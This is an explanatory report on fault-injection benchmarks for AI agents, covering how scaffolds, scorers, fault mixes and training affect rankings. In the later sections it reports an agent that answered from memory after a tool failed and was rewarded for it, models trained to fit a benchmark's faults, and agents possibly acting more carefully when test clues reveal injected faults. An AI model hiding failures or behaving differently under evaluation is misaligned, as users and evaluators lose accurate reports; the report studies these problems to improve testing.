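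Across all five models, the agents adopted the missing update in 101 of 141 runs. Evidence that the tool was wrong arrived before first use in 17 of these runs, after first use in 27, and never in the other 57. Only the first 17 failures can support a claim that agents trusted a tool despite having seen such evidence.

When the researchers removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. The researchers do not claim that the timing of the evidence caused the whole increase, since removing the cue may have changed the agents' behaviour in other ways.

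Success, like failure, can have several causes. An agent may end with the right answer because it weighed conflicting evidence correctly, because it routinely checks every update, or because it never needed the false information. In five runs with an altered item option, for example, the agent never used the affected fact. A tester who counts such runs as recoveries will overestimate how well the agent detects faults.

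*SSCBench* therefore separates three achievements that a single recovery score can combine: *prevention* (avoiding the first mistake), *revision* (later dropping the false belief) and *repair* (undoing any harm already done). Agents stopped endorsing the false claim in 26 of 27 runs when evidence about a missing update arrived after the mistake, but they still endorsed it at the end of 14 of 17 runs when they had made the mistake despite earlier evidence. An agent can also revise its belief without repairing the harm, for example by admitting that the flight has not been changed but still not changing it.

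Scoring these events automatically is difficult. The researchers compared several automatic methods with human judgements of 120 faulted runs. Of the methods they applied to all 120, the two best were fairly good at detecting whether an agent had adopted a fault, but they identified the exact step where it first did so in only about half of the relevant cases. Another method, which looked for violations of rules learned from clean data, flagged 29 of 32 faulted runs where the agent had not relied on the false information, because it detected the fault itself rather than a mistake by the agent.

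## Does the ranking reflect the model or the software around it?

The ranking usually reflects both, because a benchmark runs every model inside a scaffold, the software around the model. A ranking describes the models only if the scaffold leaves the decisions being tested to them. A scaffold that retries calls and cleans up data can make very different models tie, and changing the scaffold can change their order.

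### Faults that the scaffold handles first

Suppose two models attempt the six-call Lisbon booking, and each attempt at a call has an independent 10 percent chance of timing out. When a timeout reaches the model, the weaker model recovers half the time and the stronger one 95 percent of the time. One scaffold passes every timeout to the model. Another tries each call up to three times first, so the model sees an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens in 0.1 percent of calls. If we ignore the extra calls that recovery takes, the success rates are:

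| Scaffold | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on every timeout | 73.5% | 97.0% |
| Tries each call up to three times | 99.7% | 99.97% |

With the second scaffold, a tester would need roughly 3,500 runs per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting any difference between the models. If each model ran in a different scaffold, the weaker model could rank first, with 99.7 percent against 97.0 percent for the stronger one.

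Retries can also make both models fail. If the timed-out payment went through, a scaffold that repeats every timed-out call buys a second ticket before either model receives an error. Both models are then marked as failing, even though the scaffold caused the duplicate purchase.

Developers can get this kind of software ready-made, and Woo and colleagues list several examples. An add-on for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model advice on what went wrong. LangChain has a retry component, and OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's failure into a message that the developer can customise. Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluations of these components when they searched in October 2026.

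Even a scaffold that clears no faults can affect the ranking by how it reports them. In the same study, some software removed the failed call and its error from the conversation and left only a note about them. With this format, Llama models made severe errors about when to stop calling tools and tell the user. Keeping the failed call and adding the note afterwards avoided the problem, but no single format was best for every model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs that occur only when a certain model response triggers an abnormal reaction in the scaffold, so inspecting the model or the scaffold alone does not explain them.

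### Seven models, one submission

ComtradeBench, the trade-records benchmark, shows that a scaffold can almost completely hide differences between models. Its original scaffold retries refused requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the result. The model supplies only a few details, such as which query to run. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

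A separate problem is that the original scorer grades the form of the submission and the agent's report, not the data. For example, it compares the number of submitted rows with the number the agent reported. When Zhang and colleagues gave it 2,345 invented records with a tidy report, it awarded 0.987 out of 1, the same as for the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report got 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the scaffold and the scorer separately. In one version, the original scaffold made the decisions. In the other, the model made them all and wrote the final records itself. They graded every run with both the original scorer and a new one that compares the submission with the true records. They tested seven models on the task with duplicated records, using five seeds for each combination of model and scaffold.

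When the scaffold made the decisions, all seven models submitted byte-for-byte identical files on every seed, so even a better scorer could not separate them. Every model got 0.987 from the original scorer and 1.000 against the true records.

When the models made the decisions, they scored as follows:

| Model | Score against the true records | Score from the original scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
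| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

Changing only the scaffold produced differences, but the original scorer measured them incorrectly. GPT-5's score was 0.18 below Sonnet's on a scale from 0 to 1, although both had submitted perfect data, and Llama scored above 0.5 for submissions that were entirely wrong. The scores covered the full scale and matched the quality of the data only when Zhang and colleagues changed both the scaffold and the scorer.

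The experiment is strong evidence that the original leaderboard did not measure the models, but much weaker evidence about how they rank. Four of the seven models still tie at 1.000, so the repaired test divides them into three groups on this task. GPT-4o's 0.400 would fit two perfect runs out of five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The experiment also covers only one task, on which GPT-4o failed because it requested a page that did not exist.

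When the model makes every decision, it also has to write out the cleaned records in full, which takes about 54 tokens per row. A test without a helpful scaffold can therefore end up measuring how much text a model can write. Llama scored zero because of this writing step, though it had fetched about 83 percent of the records in a version where the scaffold wrote the file. On a larger task with 750 rows, a full submission would need about 40,000 tokens, but the models had an output limit of 6,000 or 12,000. No model could have scored above 0.46 on that task, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main results.

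### When does a score describe the model?

Zhang and colleagues propose a condition for reading a score as a model's capability:

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

Here *D*-claimed is the set of decisions the benchmark claims to measure, and *D*-model is the set of decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in the first set must also be in the second. For instance, if a benchmark claims to test recovery from payment timeouts, the model must choose whether to pay again or check the itinerary.

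The condition is necessary, but the decision must also vary between runs, and different choices must lead to different average results. The first version of their test of escalating faults showed no such variation, because the models could skip a page but never did. A larger sample would not have helped. The scorer must also give better work a higher score, which the original ComtradeBench scorer did not do.

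A tester can check part of this before running any models, by trying simple rules such as "always retry" and "always skip" in their place. If every rule gets the same score, the benchmark does not measure the choice between them. If a fixed rule does as well as the best models, as the script on the original leaderboard nearly did, the test is probably too easy for them.

When a benchmark fails the condition, its designers can either return the decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the model and scaffold together. Relabelling is easier and leaves the task unchanged. Returning the decisions makes the score a better measure of the model, but it can change the task, as the 750-row example shows.

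Zhang and colleagues argue that when a benchmark meets all these requirements, any difference in score on matched seeds must come from the models' behaviour. Testers still need to repeat runs, because a model's behaviour can vary even on the same seed.

### Four scaffolds for the same benchmark

τ-bench, the benchmark for customer-service agents, has a sound scorer by this standard, because it checks the final state of the database. It also comes with four scaffolds. In the *tool-calling* scaffold, the model uses its built-in format for calling tools. The *few-shot* scaffold adds worked examples. In *act*, the model writes its next action as text, and in *ReAct* it writes out its reasoning first.

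These choices also introduce other differences. For example, if a model writes a malformed tool call, the tool-calling scaffold ends the run, while the ReAct scaffold lets it continue.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in each scaffold on the same 15 retail tasks, once per task, and changed nothing else. The table gives the number of tasks each model completed:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
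|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o's score changed the most, falling from 0.667 with the tool-calling scaffold to 0.400 with ReAct, a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet for first place under act and came last under ReAct.

With 15 tasks per combination, these changes could easily be noise. No model's scores on its best and worst scaffolds differed significantly (for GPT-4o, p = 0.29). When Zhang and colleagues repeated Sonnet's tool-calling runs with the same settings, it completed 13 tasks instead of 11. GPT-4o and Haiku are never more than one task apart, so repeating the runs could reverse their order in any row. Sonnet came first or joint first in all four scaffolds, so its lead seems to depend less on the scaffold than the order of the other two does.

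The choice of scaffold accounted for about 2.9 percent of the variation in results, and the choice of model for 0.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues interpret this only as a sign that the scaffold mattered more in their sample. Testing three models that differed more in ability would have raised the model's share. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models under test, to play the customer.

The experiment injected no faults, so it shows that scaffolds may change ordinary scores but not whether they change recovery. Tests with faults give mixed evidence. *AgentCheck* ran Gemini in two agent loops, one of them a ReAct loop, and Gemini passed 96 of 120 tests in both. The other three models passed between 77 and 105, so the model mattered more than the loop in that test. The three-scaffold experiment by Iannillo and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that one scaffold was more resilient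 than another, and no clear advantage for the larger model.

### Do some systems cope better whatever the model?

AgentChaos is a fault-injection tool for comparing whole agent systems. Its web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, reports that the systems ranked in the same order with four different models, and concludes that a system's architecture determines its robustness.

Most of the systems compared use several agents that work together. AutoGen's two agents converse, MAD's agents debate, and EvoMAC's agents revise their work over several rounds. MapCoder passes work from planner to coder to debugger. According to IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the description published with the code, the developers rebuilt all of them on Google's ADK and kept each system's original pattern of interaction. This makes the comparison cleaner, but AutoGen's result applies to its conversation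 pattern, not to the software a developer would install.

The developers measured the drop in *pass@1*, the share of problems solved at the first attempt, from clean runs to runs with faults. The page gives these drops on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in percentage points:

| Model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.48 | 19.44 | 24.20 | 48.61 |
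| GPT-5.2 | 23.53 | 21.42 | 18.26 | 49.32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.87 | 15.38 | 17.73 | 46.48 |
| Seed 1.8 | 20.55 | 20.00 | 19.11 | 46.76 |

The table contradicts the claim. MapCoder has by far the largest drop with every model, but the order of the other three systems depends on the model. EvoMAC has the smallest drop with Claude and the third smallest with the other models. MAD has the smallest drop with GPT-5.2 and Seed, and the third smallest with Claude.

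The table shows that MapCoder did much worse than the other three systems with all four models. Among those three, there is little sign that the system matters more than the model. Their drops differ by 1.4 to 5.7 points when the model is the same, and changing the model within one system moves the drop by 5.1 to 6.5 points. The page gives no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

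MapCoder's weakness may come from its pipeline design, in which each stage depends on the one before it, so a damaged plan can spoil everything that follows. A system that revises its work over several rounds can replace the damaged part later. AgentChaos reports, on the page for its software package, that a single early fault lowered the pass rate of pipeline systems by up to 83.87 percent.

The design of the test also favours the conclusion that architecture matters. AgentChaos intercepts the model's reply on its way to the agent software and replaces it with an error, cuts it short or garbles it. The model can then help only if the software calls it again or shows it the damaged text, so a large part of what the test measures is how the software reacts to a bad reply. A model that is very good at recovering from tool failures might gain nothing from that skill here, because AgentChaos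 doesn't break the tools.

The ranking also depends on which tasks are counted and on each system's clean score. After each run, the developers check whether the fault occurred and leave out the tasks where it didn't, so each system's average may cover a different set of tasks. The page gives the drop from the clean score but not the clean score itself, so a reader can't tell which system solved the most problems under faults.

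Even a correct ranking of systems would hold only for some fault schedules. AgentChaos can inject a fault once, in the first three matching calls, in each matching call with a probability of 0.3, or in every matching call. According to the page, the differences between the systems disappeared when every call was faulty.

### Which of the two should a leaderboard rank?

Ranking whole systems is legitimate because that is what people use. A travel company buying an agent doesn't need to know whether the model or the scaffold saved a booking. If the scaffold recovers safely from every timeout, that is a strength of the product, and the company would learn less about what it is buying from a test with the retries switched off.

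But the score then measures the model and scaffold together. If the company replaces the model, changes the number of retries or moves to another scaffold, it needs to test again. The model's developer also can't take sole credit for the score. In the booking example, 99.7 percent is a fair score for the system that uses the weaker model, but it would be very misleading if reported under the model's name alone.

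A developer choosing a model for an existing scaffold needs to compare models by running them all in the same scaffold, but the result still depends on which scaffold is used. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks to a common scaffold and compared the new scores with the published ones. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0 percent. In the common scaffold, GPT-4o scored 28.7 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.7 percent.

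Few people would conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo is the better customer-service agent. After reading some of the runs, the researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's short replies were easy to execute. Other differences between the original and new tests may have contributed. These tests also had no injected faults, but formatting errors that make a tool call fail would presumably make retries after an injected fault fail too.

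UniACE makes the scaffold a stated condition of the test, but Zhu and colleagues accept that it doesn't remove the scaffold's effect. A common scaffold is fair in that every model gets the same one, but it can still suit one model better than another.

The two kinds of leaderboard therefore need different entries:

| | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| What may differ between entries | The model, the scaffold and their settings | Only the model and its settings |
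| What each entry must name | The exact model and scaffold, with versions, retry limits, waiting times and any rules for repairing data | The exact model and its settings |
| What the leaderboard must state once for all entries | The tasks, the fault schedule, where the faults enter and how the scorer works | The same, plus the common scaffold, the decisions it makes itself and how it reports errors to the model |
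| What a high score means | This combination works well under these faults | This model works well under these faults in this scaffold |

A ranking of systems should also list the average number of calls and the cost, because a scaffold can often raise the success rate by retrying more.

Both kinds should report how many faults occurred and how many reached the model. In the booking example, 1,000 calls through the retrying scaffold would produce about 111 timeouts, and only one would reach the model. Readers could tell from those two numbers that the score barely measures how the model handles timeouts.

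The most informative design runs every model in several scaffolds and publishes the results for each combination. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) treats models, scaffolds and benchmarks as separate dimensions. Its analysis took 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per run. Adding several fault schedules and repeated runs would multiply that cost.

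A tester with less money could use two scaffolds that differ as much as possible, one that passes every error straight to the model and one with the retries and checks a careful developer would add. If model A beats model B in both by more than the noise, a buyer has good reason to expect the same in a similar scaffold. If the order changes, the result from the scaffold closer to the buyer's own is the better guide.

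## Can models be trained for the test, and do results carry over to real use?

Developers can train a model on the faults that a benchmark injects. Random timing does little to prevent this, because the kinds of fault and the wording of the error messages are still predictable. Such training can produce real improvements, some of which extend to kinds of fault not included in it. Whether a score predicts performance in real use also depends on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones and how often real ones occur.

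### Training on random disturbances

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with *domain randomisation*, a method from robotics. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator randomly vary conditions such as friction and surface textures, so that the real world is less likely to fall outside what the robot has practised. Zhou and colleagues instead varied the text and tools that an agent works with.

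The benchmark has 199 short tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance, in four families. The user's request or the tool descriptions may contain typos or unusual wording. The list of tools may include duplicates or near-duplicates. A tool's name may suggest that it is cheap when its description lists a higher cost. Finally, the agent's first tool call may return a runtime error, such as a timeout. The agent then gets full credit if it makes the correct call on its next turn. Runtime errors occur only on the first call, so the benchmark doesn't vary their timing.

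The training started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and an existing recipe for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for choosing the right tool and inputs. Zhou and colleagues replaced the recipe's 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 kinds of disturbance that are not runtime errors. They left runtime errors out on purpose, to see whether the training would help with them anyway. The table gives the percentage of tasks that different versions of the model solved:

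| Training | No disturbance | Misleading tool information | Runtime error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Accuracy across all the disturbed tasks was 40.4 percent after reinforcement learning on clean examples and 46.3 percent after the same training on disturbed ones. Training on disturbed examples also reduced the drop in accuracy from runtime errors by about 27 percent, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the training included no such errors.

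That gain looks smaller compared with the original model, which lost 23.7 points to runtime errors before any of this training. The disturbed examples may mainly have prevented a weakness that training on clean examples creates. Each of these losses has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the comparison is rough.

In the 1,194 runs with a runtime error, the model gave up without another tool call 380 times after training on clean examples and about 240 times after training on disturbed ones. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on disturbed examples made the model more persistent.

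They also measured how much it helps to train on the same kind of disturbance that appears in the test. They trained two more models on equal amounts of data and tested both on misleading tool information. The model trained only on altered text and confusing lists of tools solved 23.0 percent of these tasks, compared with 18.8 percent after clean training (95 percent confidence interval for the gain: 1.6 to 6.8 points). The model also trained on misleading tool information solved 30.3 percent. A little over a third of the total gain therefore came from training on other kinds of disturbance, and the rest required training on the same kind.

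### Interruptions kept for the evaluation

A benchmark can make its faults harder to memorise by reserving some of them for the test. For OSWorld-Noisy, Zhou and colleagues reserved 24 of their 153 interruption programs. Of the full set, 45 imitate a person working in another window, 99 produce background interruptions such as notifications and dialogs, and 9 interfere with the window the agent is using, for example by partly covering it.

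An agent may already have the skill needed to deal with a reserved program, even though the program is new to it. If it has learned to close an update notice with the Escape key, it can probably close a backup notice the same way. Reserving a whole category, such as every program that moves or covers the agent's window, would be a harder test of whether the agent can adapt.

Under interruptions, the original model solved 61 of the 300 tasks, and the version trained with interruptions solved 87. Of the 26 extra tasks, 19 were among the 86 used in training, which were easier to begin with because the researchers chose tasks that the original model sometimes solved. On the other 214, the total rose only from 4 to 11. A version trained on the same tasks without interruptions solved 85, so most of the improvement came from practising the tasks.

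Training with interruptions may have backfired when the team used a different method, which updates the model as it attempts tasks. The version trained with interruptions solved six fewer interrupted tasks than the version trained without them, though that difference could be noise. The results from the team's own method are better evidence of a general benefit. On each of 12 separate tests of visual skills, all without interruptions, the version trained with interruptions did at least as well as the version trained without them.

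### Better recovery or a better fit to the test?

Training on faults is a real improvement if what the agent has learned still helps when the details of the fault change. AgentRobustBench's runtime errors can't show this, because a correct second call always gets full credit. This holds even when the error is for invalid or expired user credentials, where retrying is pointless and a good agent should tell the user. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version in which the timeout could recur on retries, up to three times in all. Recovery fell from 47.7 to 14.6 percent for the model trained on clean examples, so retrying may be much less effective after several errors than after one.

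Training can also teach a harmful habit. In ReliabilityBench, a timed-out payment has never gone through, so a model trained against that injector would learn to pay again immediately. If 30 percent of real timeouts occurred after the airline had charged the card, the model would buy about 300 duplicate tickets for every 1,000 timed-out payments. Its benchmark score would not reflect this error.

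The judge that scores the agents can also reward bad behavior. In one run of the MCP-Injector experiment, an agent couldn't reach its map tool, told the user so and offered to try another approach. The judge gave it 0 out of 10 on every measure. In another run, an agent couldn't fetch a list of conferences, so it answered from memory and scored 9.4 for completing the task. Two runs don't show how the judge behaves in general, but a developer who trained a model to score well with this judge might end up with an agent that hides failures from users.

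A tester can look for these problems by changing one feature of the faults after training:

| Feature changed after training | What it suggests if the gain remains |
|---|---|
| Wording of the error message | The model has not just memorised the message |
| Kind of fault | The model has learned a habit that works more widely |
| How long the fault lasts | The model can tell when to stop retrying |
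| Whether the action took effect before the error | The model checks before it repeats an action |

### Public seeds and selective results

If the seed and the injector are both public, other people can reproduce the results, but a developer can also work out when the faults are due before running the test and adjust an agent's instructions until the agent copes with that particular schedule. A benchmark can avoid this by publishing some seeds for practice, ranking models on new ones, and releasing the new seeds afterwards so that others can check the scores.

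Secret seeds offer little protection if developers can run the test as often as they like. AgentRobustBench's test files and scorer are public, and its leaderboard accepts uploaded answers, so a developer can score many versions of a model privately and upload the best one. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 benchmarks and lists unlimited runs among the 57 problems it identifies. It rates the severity of this problem at 0.8 out of 1 and estimates that restricting evaluation on demand makes it 70 percent less likely. Both figures are expert judgements, not measurements. The paper also acknowledges that a more private benchmark may be less useful for research.

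Repeated attempts can raise an agent's best score even if the agent never changes. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, the best of ten full runs will average about 2.3 points above the agent's true mean if scores are roughly normally distributed. Using the same fault schedule every time doesn't prevent this. A leaderboard can limit the number of submissions or publish the average of all of them.

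Developers can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a new version of a model is no better than the old one, and its developer compares the two on each of AgentRobustBench's 22 kinds of disturbance. With the usual 5 percent significance level and independent results, there is a 43 percent chance that the new version will look significantly better on at least one kind. A developer who reports only that result will mislead readers. Choosing among fault rates, seeds or scaffolds creates the same problem. Readers need to know how many comparisons the developer made and how all of them turned out.

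### Can the agent recognise an injected fault?

Artificial faults can contain clues that real ones lack. AgentRobustBench uses one fixed message for each kind of runtime error, while real services word their errors in many ways. MCP-Injector imitates incorrect data by giving each word in a response a 35 percent chance of being replaced with a random value of the same type. A page with about a third of its words replaced would look abnormal, unlike a page with an outdated ticket price. MCP-Injector's permanent faults also affect every tool at once, which is less plausible unless the tools share a connection or a login.

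According to Iannillo and colleagues, MCP-Injector adds a header to the responses it alters so that logging software can tell them from real faults. The model may also see this header, depending on whether the scaffold passes it on with the response or removes it. A tester can check by searching for the header in the exact text the model received.

An agent that noticed such a clue might be more careful in the test than in real use. In ToolMaze, when a prompt warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about possible failures, its success rate rose from 49.0 to 75.5 percent with brief error messages and from 5.8 to 27.8 percent with brief wrong data. A header would probably have a smaller effect than an explicit warning, but it could still raise the score.

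The MCP-Injector experiment can't show whether this happened, because it didn't compare faults with and without the header. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agent often suspected a mistake in its own request, such as a wrong parameter or format, and never clearly worked out whether a fault was permanent. This suggests that it took the errors at face value, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour. A direct test would run the same tasks and faults with and without the header. If the agent did better with the header, its benchmark score would probably overstate how well it handles real faults.

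### Where a realistic mix of faults comes from

To work out MCP-Injector's mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers in September 2025, with up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. They filtered the resulting 103,166 discussion threads down to 57,240 by removing duplicates, build problems, threads in other languages and other unsuitable material. GPT-4o classified each remaining thread by the type of failure and how long it lasted. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, and their agreement was high.

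Most of the threads, 42,411 in all, did not describe a failure. In another 1,005, the type or duration was unclear. The remaining 13,824 determined the mix:

| Type of failure | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 9,075 | 669 | 97 |
| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 |
| No response | 963 | 167 | 4 |
| Output in an invalid format | 511 | 47 | 1 |
| Minor mistake in the output | 177 | 15 | 0 |
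| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 |
| Total | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 |

The injector picks each combination with a probability equal to its share of the total. Permanent error messages, for example, have a probability of 9,075/13,824, or 65.6 percent. Permanent failures of all types have a combined probability of 91.3 percent.

That share is high partly because people tend to report problems that persist. If a tool times out once and works on the next attempt, few users will report it, and the developers would struggle to reproduce it. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe the mix as a stress test. They also cite a study of software faults in space missions, which classed 61.4 percent of 520 faults as a type that recurs reliably under the same conditions. That supports the idea that lasting faults are common, but the share is well below 91.3 percent.

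The bias can be large. Suppose a group of tools has 100 permanent faults and 10,000 brief ones in a year, and users report 90 percent of the permanent faults but 0.1 percent of the brief ones. That gives 90 reports of permanent faults and 10 of brief ones, so permanent faults make up 90 percent of the reports but only about 1 percent of the faults.

Testers also can't use reports to calculate how often tools fail, because they need both the number of failed calls and the total number of calls. A thread counts once whether the problem affected one call or a million, and people don't open threads about calls that worked. Iannillo and colleagues therefore say that their mix does not represent operational failure rates.

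The faults that agents met in the experiment also differed from the mix. Permanent incorrect output had a 12.5 percent chance of selection but accounted for 28.9 percent of the injected faults, because agents kept calling tools that seemed to work. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were intermittent or transient, so the experiment can't show how well agents recover from brief failures.

How long a test assumes a failure will last also affects which agents do well. After a runtime error in AgentRobustBench, repeating the correct call earns full credit, but in MCP-Injector the error message is usually permanent, and repeating the call then achieves nothing. An agent trained for one of these tests could therefore do worse on the other. A company choosing an agent needs to know how often its own tools recover between attempts.

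### From frequent faults to rare ones

Benchmarks often use high fault rates because low ones waste runs. If each call in the six-call Lisbon booking has a 1 percent chance of failing, about 94 percent of runs will contain no fault, and it will take about 1,700 runs to get 100 with at least one. At 30 percent, it will take about 113.

However, the best model at a high fault rate may not be the best at a low one. Suppose that the success rates of two models depend on the fault probability *p* as follows:

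$$S_A = 0.80 - 0.6p, \qquad S_B = 0.70 - 0.1p$$

Model A completes more tasks when its tools work, but faults do it more harm:

| Fault probability | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 70.0% | A |
| 0.01 | 79.4% | 69.9% | A |
| 0.1 | 74.0% | 69.0% | A |
| 0.2 | 68.0% | 68.0% | Tie |
| 0.3 | 62.0% | 67.0% | B |

A benchmark that tests only with failures on 30 percent of calls will rank B first by 5 points. A company whose tools fail on 1 percent of calls would choose B from that ranking and complete 9.5 fewer tasks per hundred than with A. Runs without injected failures would be a much better guide for this company, since A leads by 10 points in them.

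Drawing a straight line between results at *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.3 gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that success falls linearly. Suppose instead that an agent completes 80 percent of clean runs, makes 30 calls per task and recovers from half of its faults. By the formula for independent faults, it completes less than 1 percent of tasks at *p* = 0.3. At *p* = 0.01, a straight line would predict 77 percent success, but the formula gives 69 percent. With a scaffold that retries failed calls, a straight line can instead underestimate success at low fault rates, because retries may clear nearly all faults at a low rate but far fewer at a high one.

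Testers should therefore measure success at several failure rates, including zero and at least one close to what they expect in real use. Noise will still make the crossing point uncertain. If the measured gaps between A and B at 0 and 0.3 were both 3 points too low, the straight-line estimate of the crossing point would be 0.14 instead of 0.2, and if both were 3 points too high, it would be 0.26.

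A company can estimate its fault rate by dividing the number of failed calls in its logs by the total number of calls. If that rate is far below the one at which the models perform equally well, uncertainty about the exact tie point won't affect which model the company should choose. But it may still need targeted faults to check for rare, expensive mistakes, such as paying twice after a timeout.
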